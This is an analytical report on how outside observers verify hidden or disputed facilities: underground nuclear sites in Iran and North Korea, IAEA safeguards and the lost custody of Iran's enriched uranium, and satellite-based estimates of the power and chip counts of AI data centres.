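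An enrichment plant also needs little floor area. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. They told him it had 2,000 centrifuges and could perform 8,000 separative work units a year. The building was about 120 m long and 15 m wide, or 1,800 square metres. The hypothetical cavity, with 20,000 square metres of floor, could hold eleven such plants. Foreign analysts had watched Yongbyon from above for decades, but none had publicly identified the plant before Hecker's visit.

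Centrifuge plants also release little material, because the uranium gas inside the machines is below atmospheric pressure and a leak mostly lets air in. An underground plant has no distinctive cooling system or large power supply, whereas a buried data centre would have much more heat to get rid of.

### Fordow

Iran's second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom, is inside a mountain on a former military base. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a new enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they had known about the plant and accused Iran of hiding it.

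US officials told reporters that day that they had watched the site for several years. They said it could hold about 3,000 centrifuges and was not yet operating. They had kept quiet until they had strong evidence that it was an enrichment plant. They believed Iran had written to the IAEA because it had learned that the site was no longer secret.

Suspicion seems to have started with signs visible from above. Time magazine, which interviewed CIA director Leon Panetta that October, reported that Western agencies noticed unusual activity at the mountain in 2006. Iran then moved an anti-aircraft battery there, which suggested that the site was important but did not show what it was for.

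The evidence of the plant's purpose came from design information that several member states gave the IAEA. In November 2009 the agency reported that this information was extensive and matched what its inspectors had seen on their first visit in October. Satellites cannot photograph a floor plan inside a mountain, so the information must have come from people, documents or intercepted communications, and the governments concerned have not said which.

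The agency also had commercial satellite pictures that showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran said that it had dug the tunnels as one of several shelters in case of attack, and had assigned them to enrichment only in the second half of 2007. If so, no study of the tunnels before then could have revealed that they would be used for enrichment, because Iran had not yet decided it. Iranian files that Israel seized in 2018 contradict this account. According to the files, Fordow was part of Iran's earlier nuclear weapons programme and was intended from the start to make weapons-grade uranium.

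After the three governments announced roughly where the plant was, outside analysts found the tunnels in archived commercial satellite images within days. Anyone could have bought those images years earlier, but nobody outside government knew which mountain to look at.

### Kumchang-ri

Analysts wrongly suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had found a huge underground project about 40 km from Yongbyon. Satellite pictures showed thousands of workers digging into a mountainside. Some American officials believed that North Korea was building a reactor there, or a plant to extract plutonium. Either would have broken a 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme.

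The scale of the digging and the distance from Yongbyon were weak evidence. North Korea's army puts much of its equipment underground, so the country has many large excavations unrelated to its nuclear programme.

North Korea at first asked for $300 million to let Americans in. In March 1999, after months of talks, it agreed to visits, and the United States promised food aid at about the same time. An American team spent several days at the site that May. The State Department reported that the tunnel complex was unfinished and mostly empty, and that it held no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor, especially one like Yongbyon's, and not well suited to a plutonium plant. A second team found the site unchanged in May 2000.

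The North Koreans had enough time to remove equipment in the two months between the agreement and the visit. They probably did not have enough time to hide a cavern made for a reactor, since they would have had to fill it in under satellite surveillance. The finding about the tunnels' shape was therefore much more reliable than a finding about their contents would have been.

The visitors did not learn what the tunnels were for. The State Department could not rule out that North Korea had intended them for some other nuclear use, and it noted that they could later house a plutonium plant if substantially modified.

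### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La in Persian (*kolang* means pickaxe), stands about 2 km south of the Natanz enrichment complex. In July 2020 an explosion destroyed the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, and Iran blamed sabotage. That September its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced a larger replacement "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", according to CP24's *What is Pickaxe Mountain, the Iranian nuclear-linked site threatened by Trump?* (2026). Work on the tunnels began within months.

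Iran's account fits the timing well and explains the depth, since a government that had just lost an assembly hall to saboteurs had good reason to bury the next one. The Institute's analysts accept that the complex will assemble centrifuges but suspect it will have other uses too. Albright and Burkhard (April 2025) argued in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* that there was probably room for a small enrichment plant as well. Iran had installed about 6,000 advanced centrifuges at Fordow and Natanz over the previous year, all made outside IAEA monitoring, and they thought it could have secretly installed a few thousand more in the mountain.

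This argument concerns what Iran could do, and there has been little evidence that it planned to do so. In the summer of 2022, government experts from one Western country told the Institute that their government expected an enrichment plant there, but they offered no concrete evidence. Spare floor space would also be expected if Iran wanted a large assembly hall with room to grow, so the likelihood ratio of the floor space as evidence for enrichment is not much above 1.

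In the war of June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear plants and destroyed its uranium metal plant at Isfahan. That October, Rodgers suggested in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* that Iran might also move uranium metal work into the mountain to replace the lost plant. This too is an inference from Iran's needs, and nothing visible at the site points specifically to metal work.

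**Iran's obligations.** The IAEA has never entered the complex, which is not among the 22 declared facilities listed in the agency's report on Iran of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Iran and the agency disagree about whether Iran must declare it. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, a state must submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021, although the agency considers it still binding. The older version requires notice only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Under that version, Iran might never have to declare a hall for assembling centrifuges, because no uranium would go into it.

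In April 2025 Grossi said he had repeatedly asked Iran what the tunnels were for. "They are telling us, it's none of your business," he told reporters (Al-Monitor, 2025). He said he did not want to speculate, but that Iran might use the tunnels to store undeclared material.

The June 2025 strikes did not hit Pickaxe Mountain, and analysts disagreed about whether Iran sped up construction there afterward. Rodgers compared images from 30 June and 30 September and concluded that Iran had stepped up construction since the strikes and had built a security wall around the whole site. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso looked at the same months in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* and judged that Iran was finishing the complex at about its pre-war pace.

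The Institute's case is stronger for this period because its analysts had earlier pictures to compare against. Those pictures, from March 2025, already showed long stretches of the wall, with a gap on the western side. Iran therefore started the wall months before the war and finished it afterward. Someone comparing only the June and September pictures could easily mistake the wall for a response to the bombing.

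The same range contains a separate, smaller tunnel complex that dates from 2007. An image from 10 August 2025 shows thick concrete slabs over its entrances, similar to those Iran put on Fordow's ventilation shafts before the United States bombed it on 22 June. Albright and colleagues at the Institute cited the slabs and a truck that was leaving the area on 18 June when they asked whether Iran had moved uranium or equipment into the tunnels before the strikes. The slabs are consistent with that, but a government that had just been bombed might well reinforce any tunnel it owned, and a single truck is very weak evidence.

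In November 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that tunnelling at the main complex was nearly finished but that the facility was not yet operating.

Iran had reinforced two of the entrances by February 2026, according to *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026). A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February, and the attackers again did not strike the mountain. On 1 April both eastern entrances were clear. By 22 April grey earth partly blocked them, and Iran would probably have needed heavy machinery to reopen them, according to an item published with Iran International's *Iran tells vessels Strait of Hormuz ports ready to provide maritime services* (2026).

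Work continued through the western entrances, which stayed open. On 17 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme. Late that month satellites photographed vehicles on the roads to the western entrances. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) argued that any reasonable reading of the promise ruled out more construction. The foundation campaigns for pressure on Iran, and the quoted phrase does not mention construction.

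The most thorough public study, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026), appeared on 9 September. It reported more construction in 2026 than at any earlier point in the site's history. Bermudez and his colleagues at CSIS examined six years of satellite images. Those from July and August showed progress on raising and reinforcing the entrances, paving roads and removing soil. The team concluded that the builders had probably moved on from digging to fitting out the interior. The six-year baseline makes this claim of a surge better founded than the one CSIS made in 2025.

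The same study gives three reasons to think that the complex could not yet enrich uranium:

- construction was continuous;
- security inside the perimeter had not increased;
- the only vehicles and equipment in view were for building work.

These are reasonable signs for a plant that needs frequent deliveries and a guarded inner zone. They would be less reliable if Iran had put a small plant in one finished part while building continued elsewhere. In April 2025, at least one Western government worried that part of the complex might already be in use.

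**What may be inside.** Israeli intelligence has concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain after the June 2025 war, according to *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 21 July 2026). Neither Israel nor the United States has released evidence for this, and the CSIS analysts could neither confirm nor disprove it from their images. It would not contradict their judgement that enrichment had not begun if the centrifuges were only in storage, where they need no power or cooling. Rodgers told Arab News, in *Is Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?*, that the Israeli claim was circumstantial evidence that Iran might be considering enrichment or other nuclear work there.

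On 22 July 2026 Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that no nuclear activity was taking place at the site. If the complex was unfinished, that would be true under any of the rival readings, so the denial does little to help choose between them. In September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian had pointed out that satellite pictures could not show what was happening inside. He said IAEA inspectors should check on the ground, but his government was not letting them in at the time.

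As of November 2026, inspectors remain shut out. Grossi reported on 13 November that Iran had ruled out a return to regular monitoring "under the present circumstances" (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). On 26 November President Trump said that the United States would "definitely" hit Pickaxe Mountain if it attacked again, but that it had not recently seen "any real activity" there (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). His second statement is hard to reconcile with the construction in the summer's pictures, unless the work has since slowed or he meant only nuclear activity. No public evidence shows that the complex is operating.

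Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but in June 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was. By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, which it has never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Observers think Iran also keeps much of its highly enriched uranium at Isfahan.

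In late November the Institute drew attention to another tunnel site, near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. A picture from 24 November shows at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The Institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the site could be a missile base, because its location and entrances resemble those of other Iranian bases, but he told Cook it was too early to be sure. Visible construction had started in December 2025, nearly a year before the Institute's announcement.

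## Tracking what a site holds: inspections, seals and lost custody

A satellite image can lead inspectors to a tunnel, but it can't show how much uranium is inside. Inspectors can know that only if someone has measured the material and can account for what has happened to it since. The IAEA's system for this is called safeguards. Its inspectors can't watch every container all year, so they measure the uranium, seal it and come back later to check.

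### From a declaration to a finding

The state first sends the agency accounting reports, which list how much nuclear material it has, in what form and where. It also sends design information, which describes the layout of each facility and how material moves through it. Inspectors then compare the plans with the building. A door missing from the plans matters because someone could use it to take uranium out of the building, out of the cameras' view.

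To measure the uranium in a container, inspectors weigh the container and hold a detector against its wall. The detector picks up gamma rays from uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. For a more accurate result, they send a small sample of the uranium to a laboratory.

Inspectors can then close the container with a numbered seal and point a camera at it. The seal shows whether someone has opened the container, though it does not keep anyone out. An inspector who finds it intact on the next visit can rely on the earlier measurement. Seals, cameras and repeated visits provide an unbroken record, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge.

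All of this covers only material that inspectors know about. To look for anything else, they wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can find uranium particles too small to see and work out how enriched they are. A particle shows that uranium of that enrichment was once in the room, or on something that came into it, but not how much there was or where the rest is now.

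The Additional Protocol lets inspectors take such samples at places the state has not declared, during visits called complementary access. In August 2020 Iran agreed to let inspectors into two places the agency had named. Crisis Group records that they took samples at one and arranged to visit the other in September. Samples from both contained particles of processed uranium. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the agency says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material in the country until Iran resumes.

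### The material balance

Inspectors test a state's accounts with a simple sum:

unaccounted material = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of enriched uranium, receives 60 kg and ships out 35 kg. It should have 425 kg left. If inspectors find 421 kg, then 4 kg is unaccounted for.

The missing 4 kg may be explained by errors in scales and detectors, or by uranium stuck to the inside of pipes. Suppose these effects give the measured gap a standard deviation of 3 kg, and inspectors investigate any gap above 5 kg. They would then investigate about one in twenty of the years in which nobody took anything. They would catch a theft of 10 kg about 95% of the time, but a theft of 5 kg only half the time. Errors are much smaller at a store of sealed containers than at a processing plant, because inspectors can count the containers and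 check the seals.

The agency bases its targets on the amount of nuclear material a state would need for a bomb, which it calls a significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20% or more, this amount contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, since a state could turn such uranium into a weapon component in weeks.

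Inspectors need a figure for the closing stock to calculate the sum. If they cannot get in to measure it, they have no result to compare with the threshold. They cannot take the figure from the state's records, because they are checking those records.

### Where satellite images come in

When inspectors have access, images help them decide what to ask. For example, a new building missing from the design information is a reason to ask the state for an explanation or a visit. Images can also settle some questions about structures. In March 2026 the IAEA used commercial images to establish that strikes had damaged the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab.

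Questions about activity are harder to answer. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) reports that the agency saw work under way at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but could not confirm the nature or purpose of that work without access.

Analysts at the agency had noticed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium for four declared facilities nearby. On 6 February the agency wrote to Iran about the traffic and asked to verify the design of the relevant tunnels and the uranium in them. It did not treat its pictures of the traffic as a measurement of the uranium. Iran replied the same day that normal safeguards were "untenable" in the circumstances and that the complex had come under illegal attack.

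An agency that gets such an answer cannot force its way in, but it can tell its governing board, which can report the state to the UN Security Council. The board voted to report Iran in September 2026, a step that the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) presents as a duty under the agency's statute. The board did not need proof that Iran had diverted uranium to weapons, because Article 19 of Iran's agreement covers cases where the agency cannot verify that it hasn't. The Iranian news site Tabnak fairly points out that a failure to verify does not prove diversion, but the agreement lets the board act on that failure. A remote observer who has no agreement with the owner can only report that the question is open.

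### What inspectors had measured

Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have enriched uranium to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, all as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas.

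Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, or 98%. The agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's reports, earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records. If all of the stock was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with Grossi's warning, in PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs.

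The agency's reports still include the figure of 440.9 kg because there has been no later measurement. It describes Iran's stock on one day in June 2025 and does not show how much is left.

Inspectors stopped work that day. By late July the agency was telling Iran that a check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in August, and by the following February they had visited almost every declared facility that the attacks had not hit. Iran did not let them into any of the declared facilities that were hit. The second war stopped inspections again at the end of that month, and inspectors have been able to visit only Bushehr since.

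In the memorandum of June 2026, Iran and the United States agreed to decide in a final deal what to do with the enriched uranium. One option was for Iran to dilute it on site under IAEA supervision, which would have offered another way to account for the stock. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

Some lost knowledge cannot be recovered. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA used to monitor its production of centrifuges and heavy water. The IAEA (2025) judged that it would be impossible to restore continuity of knowledge about this production. Iran may have made thousands of centrifuges without being monitored, so inspectors who found 5,000 today would not know how many there should be. For the uranium enriched to 60%, however, they have a verified total from just before the break.

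### What analysts infer from images of Isfahan

In its February 2026 report, the IAEA disclosed for the first time where Iran had kept any of its uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* (2026). By then, outside analysts had been studying the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels for months.

A picture taken on 9 June 2025, four days before the first strikes, shows a flatbed truck with 18 large containers at the southern tunnel entrance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calculated that, at 30 kg per container, the truck could have carried up to 540 kg of highly enriched uranium, possibly Iran's whole stock. This is an upper limit, since nobody can tell from a picture whether a closed container is full.

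Experts interviewed for *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026) agreed that the arrangement suited hazardous or sensitive material but disagreed about the contents. Some thought the cargo could be highly enriched uranium or another material from the fuel cycle. Others suggested that Iran might have staged the scene as a signal or a deception. The agency later said that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in the same tunnels, which makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't show that this truck delivered the uranium. Inspectors were still visiting Iranian plants almost daily that week, so the agency may know more about the load than it has published.

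Pictures from the days before the American strikes of 22 June 2025 show trucks apparently sealing tunnel entrances at Isfahan and Fordow. In OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2025), the analysts David Albright and Jeffrey Lewis said this was evidence that the strikes may have missed the uranium. Sealing an entrance suggests that the owner wants to protect something, but that could equally be centrifuges or the tunnels themselves.

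Iran went back to burying entrances in January 2026. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026), in *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex*, compared pictures from 24 and 29 January:

- at the middle entrance, soil had completely blocked a door that was visible five days earlier;
- at the southern entrance, construction machinery was adding to fresh heaps of soil;
- the northern entrance, which Iran had reinforced over the previous months, was apparently still open, with vehicles nearby.

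They took the burying as preparation for more air strikes, which came a month later. They also thought it plausible that Iran was moving equipment or material into the tunnels through the northern entrance, but they did not know what was happening inside. The second inference is much weaker than the first. Vehicles would be near an open entrance whether Iran was moving things in, moving them out or reinforcing the doorway, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

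Their pictures also show six dump trucks full of soil driving towards the middle and northern entrances on 29 January. Eight days later, the agency wrote to Iran about regular vehicle movements. The agency did not publish the dates of its own pictures, but trucks carrying soil may well account for some of the traffic that worried it.

A buried entrance can work a little like a seal, because a truck can't leave through it without disturbing the soil, which a satellite can detect. This works only if every entrance is blocked and the satellite images are frequent enough to show any digging. In late January one entrance was still open, and from April Planet was withholding images of Iran. The Times of Israel's *Iran may still have access to enriched uranium* (2026) relays a New York Times report that US intelligence believed Iran could move the uranium through a "very narrow access point".

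If the Bulletin's estimate is right, all the 60% uranium would fit on one truck, so a single trip might be enough to move it. If loading took two hours and an analyst received one picture a day, taken at a random time, the chance of the picture showing the truck would be one in twelve. Optical satellites would miss any loading done at night.

In March 2026, Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels, according to Reuters. In late April, he told the Associated Press that much of it was probably still at Isfahan, The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief* (2026) reports. He added, according to The Jerusalem Post, that inspectors had been unable to confirm that the material was there or that its IAEA seals were still in place.

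### What remains unknown

On 18 November 2026 Grossi told reporters in Vienna that the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the stock about 18 months earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). Both this statement and the one he made in April can be true even if the uranium has never left the tunnels, because in April he was giving its most probable location and in November he was describing what the agency could verify.

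The agency also does not know whether Iran has enriched any of it further. This question is more pressing because inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) places the plant inside the same tunnel complex, and some diplomats also believe it is there.

If they are right and the plant works, Iran could enrich the uranium further without bringing it outside. Turning 60% uranium into 25 kg at 90%, and leaving the remainder at 20%, takes about 56 separative work units, compared with roughly 5,000 when starting from natural uranium. A plant with a tenth of the capacity North Korean officials claimed for the one they showed Hecker could do this in less than four weeks. Nobody has publicly shown that the Isfahan plant has working centrifuges or that it survived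 the bombing of the tunnels, and a satellite picture of an undisturbed entrance would look the same whether or not the plant works.

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would get no access until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met. He also accused the agency of wanting to inspect damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Whatever the agency's motives, an inspection report would help an attacker decide what to bomb again. The agency has said that it is willing to discuss how inspections could take account of Iran's security concerns, but that Iran cannot make its legal obligations depend on the removal of threats.

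### Why inspectors could restore custody

Custody of a thing means controlling it and knowing where it and every copy of it are. Outsiders no longer know where Iran's 60% enriched uranium is, but inspectors could recover most of that knowledge if they were let back in. Four properties of the material make this possible, and the same properties can be used to test claims about other things, such as AI chips and model weights.

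1. **It is scarce.** Only enrichment plants can make it, and few countries have them. Inspectors had followed production at the declared plants and had a total to check against. The total would be too low if Iran had another plant that nobody knew about.
2. **It has mass.** Inspectors can weigh it, and any that someone removes makes the remaining stock lighter. Moving it also takes containers and vehicles. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Uranium Containers* (2026) recalls that it took a month to remove about 600 kg of enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, even with its government's full cooperation. A move within one country can be far quicker if the uranium is already in containers.
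3. **It emits radiation.** An inspector with a detector can distinguish it from natural uranium, or from a container of sand, without opening the lid. The gamma rays are weak, however. A few centimetres of lead stop most of them, and no satellite could detect them through a mountain.
4. **It cannot be duplicated.** Someone who wants a second 440.9 kg has to enrich more uranium. If inspectors found the whole of the original stock in one place, they would know that none of it was anywhere else.

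The fourth property still holds if Iran has changed the uranium's form. Enriching 44 kg at 60% into 25 kg at 90% leaves 19 kg at 20%, and the total uranium-235 stays at about 26 kg. Inspectors who were given all the products could therefore add up the uranium-235 and compare it with the figure from June 2025. They could do the same if Iran had diluted the uranium or turned it into metal.

The result would probably not be exact. Suppose inspectors returned and found 425 kg. The missing 15.9 kg could be in wrecked equipment at Natanz or Fordow or in a hidden store, or it could have escaped as gas during the bombing. Part of the gap could also come from the 8 kg that inspectors had never verified. To distinguish between these explanations, inspectors would need the plants' operating records, samples from the rubble and access to the tunnels. But 15.9 kg at 60% is well under the roughly 42 kg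 that makes up a significant quantity, so even if all of it were hidden, Iran would have less than a bomb's worth from that stock.

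## Checking claims about a known AI training cluster

A satellite image can help an analyst estimate how much computing equipment a data centre could run. Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and at most large AI sites the cooling equipment that removes it stands outside the building. The amount of cooling equipment limits the site's IT power, which is the electrical power its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. An analyst who also knows which chips are inside can use the IT power to estimate roughly how many there are.

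### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the fullest public account of this method. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps an open database of large AI data centres, with estimates of the power, computing capacity and cost of each.

Its analysts first check that a building is an AI data centre and not a warehouse or a factory. They look for a combination of:

- cooling units, which are rectangular and have fans on top, around the building or on its roof;
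- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the side of the building;
- a substation, which in the United States is usually an open grey slab with electrical equipment on it, and in China is often inside a building.

Generators and cooling units can both look like rows of pale boxes. The Federation of American Scientists tells them apart by the cooling units' fans, which the generators lack.

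The analysts then work out what type of cooling the site uses, count the units and measure the fans. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans; those at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 each. A cooling tower, which cools water by letting some of it evaporate, has a few fans several metres wide. Epoch AI uses a different statistical model for each type. It built the models from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and they predict how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The next two steps are:

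IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting rather than computers. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the most power the whole facility can draw divided by the most its computing equipment can draw. Without better evidence, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very large numbers of data centres, and 1.4 for everyone else.

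One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW a tower. A permit document states the nominal capacity of the same towers as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry counts 3 gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, a unit of heat removal equal to 4,396 watts, so the permit implies:

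144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This is a good test of estimating cooling capacity from the fans, but both figures describe how much heat the towers can remove, and the building may give off much less on an ordinary day. The IT power is also lower than the cooling capacity. If Google's peak PUE is 1.2, the IT power must be between 175 and 210 MW.

To get from power to chips, the analysts use one of two formulas. If they know how many chips a site has, they can calculate its IT power without looking at the cooling:

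IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

If they don't, they estimate the number of chips from the IT power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead allows for the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. Computing capacity follows from the number of chips:

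performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the number of 8-bit operations an H100 can perform in a second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that figure, which applies only when the chip uses a shortcut called sparsity. As far as the institute knows, most leading training runs do not use it. An analyst who halved the figure for one chip but not for another would be wrong by a factor of two.

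According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, disclosed that each building there holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Crusoe has also reported an IT power of 103 MW per building. Dividing 103 MW by 50,000 and then by 1.14 gives a server power of about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI credits each building with 127,000 H100-equivalents, or about two and a half per chip.

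Few owners disclose this much. The analysts usually infer the type of chip from separate estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, and assume that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, they assume that a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

### How far off the estimates can be

The product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. The analysts have not seen errors that large. In the two cases where they found the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where they had another reference, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

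That range probably makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher before the analysts tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. They also say, more cautiously, that 80% of their IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If they estimated 100 MW, the true value would then usually be between 71 and 140 MW, but it would fall outside that range for one site in five.

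Errors of this size limit which false declarations an outsider could catch. Suppose checkers question a declaration whenever their own estimate is more than 54% higher. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the checkers will wrongly question about one honest developer in twenty. If a developer declares 100 MW, they will catch a site that really has 200 MW about 84% of the time, but a site with 150 MW slightly less than half the time.

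Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. They could tell something was wrong because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a mistake that gave a more believable figure.

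The method does not work on some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but an owner who wanted to avoid attention would have a reason to keep using it.

### Signs that a site is running

Cooling equipment shows how much computing a site could support once it is finished and full. Some of the best evidence of whether the site is running comes from the fans. Many satellite cameras record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. A spinning fan's blades are in a different position in each colour, which leaves coloured smears in the image that a stationary fan doesn't produce.

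Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these smears to date the start of operations at a campus in Inner Mongolia. On 11 June 2025, the first building was complete and had smears on some of its fans. In March 2026, the analysts saw what looked like condensed water vapour above some of its cooling towers, which suggested that it was still running. They saw no vapour above the towers of another building, which still had a crane over it, and judged that it was not yet at full capacity. Vapour is easier to see in cold air, so its absence in March is stronger evidence than it would be in August.

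By 12 May the second of these buildings had smears on some fans and cars parked in front, and the analysts counted it as operational. The cars are weak evidence, because the Federation of American Scientists treats vehicles at a finished site only as a sign that staff are probably there. Turning fans are better evidence, but fans also turn during tests and in a half-empty building, so they can't show how many chips are running.

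Thermal images can show which parts of a site are hot. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to work out when a data centre started up, and the satellite company SatVu claims that its 3.5 m thermal images can do the same from orbit. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the heat from chillers and substations changes when a site goes live, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. This is plausible, but SatVu is selling the service and gives no example of a start-up date that it detected and someone else confirmed. SatVu also claims to monitor sites in any weather, although thick cloud blocks thermal sensors.

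### Ajman

Claims about construction are the easiest to check, because the work takes months and happens in the open. Khazna Data Centers announced the start of its Ajman project on 15 October 2024, and a free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground at the site.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the building's steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that this was wrong, based on a picture from 3 April that showed unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern side. That picture leaves a little room for doubt because it was taken eighteen days before the announcement. The next picture, from 28 May, is stronger evidence against the claim. Five weeks after the announcement, the builders were still covering the foundation layer with what were probably concrete slabs. The metal framework was only nearing completion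 around 22 August, when part of the eastern end still had none.

Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the Federation acknowledges, but its timetable was less ambiguous. In October 2024 it promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, and the August picture shows that it was not going to meet that deadline. By April 2025 Khazna was saying that an "initial project phase" would be complete in December 2026. That would be 26 months after the announcement, within the 18 to 30 months that most data centres take.

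Analysts cannot use these pictures to check Khazna's claim that the site will have 20 halls of 5 MW each. They could begin to check it once the builders install the chillers.

### Colossus

At Colossus in Memphis, outsiders used pictures to check how many gas turbines xAI had installed and how many it was running. On 9 April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group that opposes the turbines, obtained photographs taken from an aeroplane that showed 35 turbines. That was more than double the number previously disclosed, according to the center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Together they could generate 422 MW (Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*).

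Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 turbines were running. The group then commissioned thermal photographs, which on 24 April showed more than 30 in operation. The Southern Environmental Law Center is a party to the dispute and chose when to take the pictures. A turbine stays warm for some time after it stops, so a few of those pictured might have been off, but it is hard to see how 15 working turbines could have looked like more than 30.

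The mayor's figure also affected estimates of how much computing xAI was doing. If the turbines were all the same size, 15 would supply about 180 MW and 30 about 360 MW, on top of grid power.

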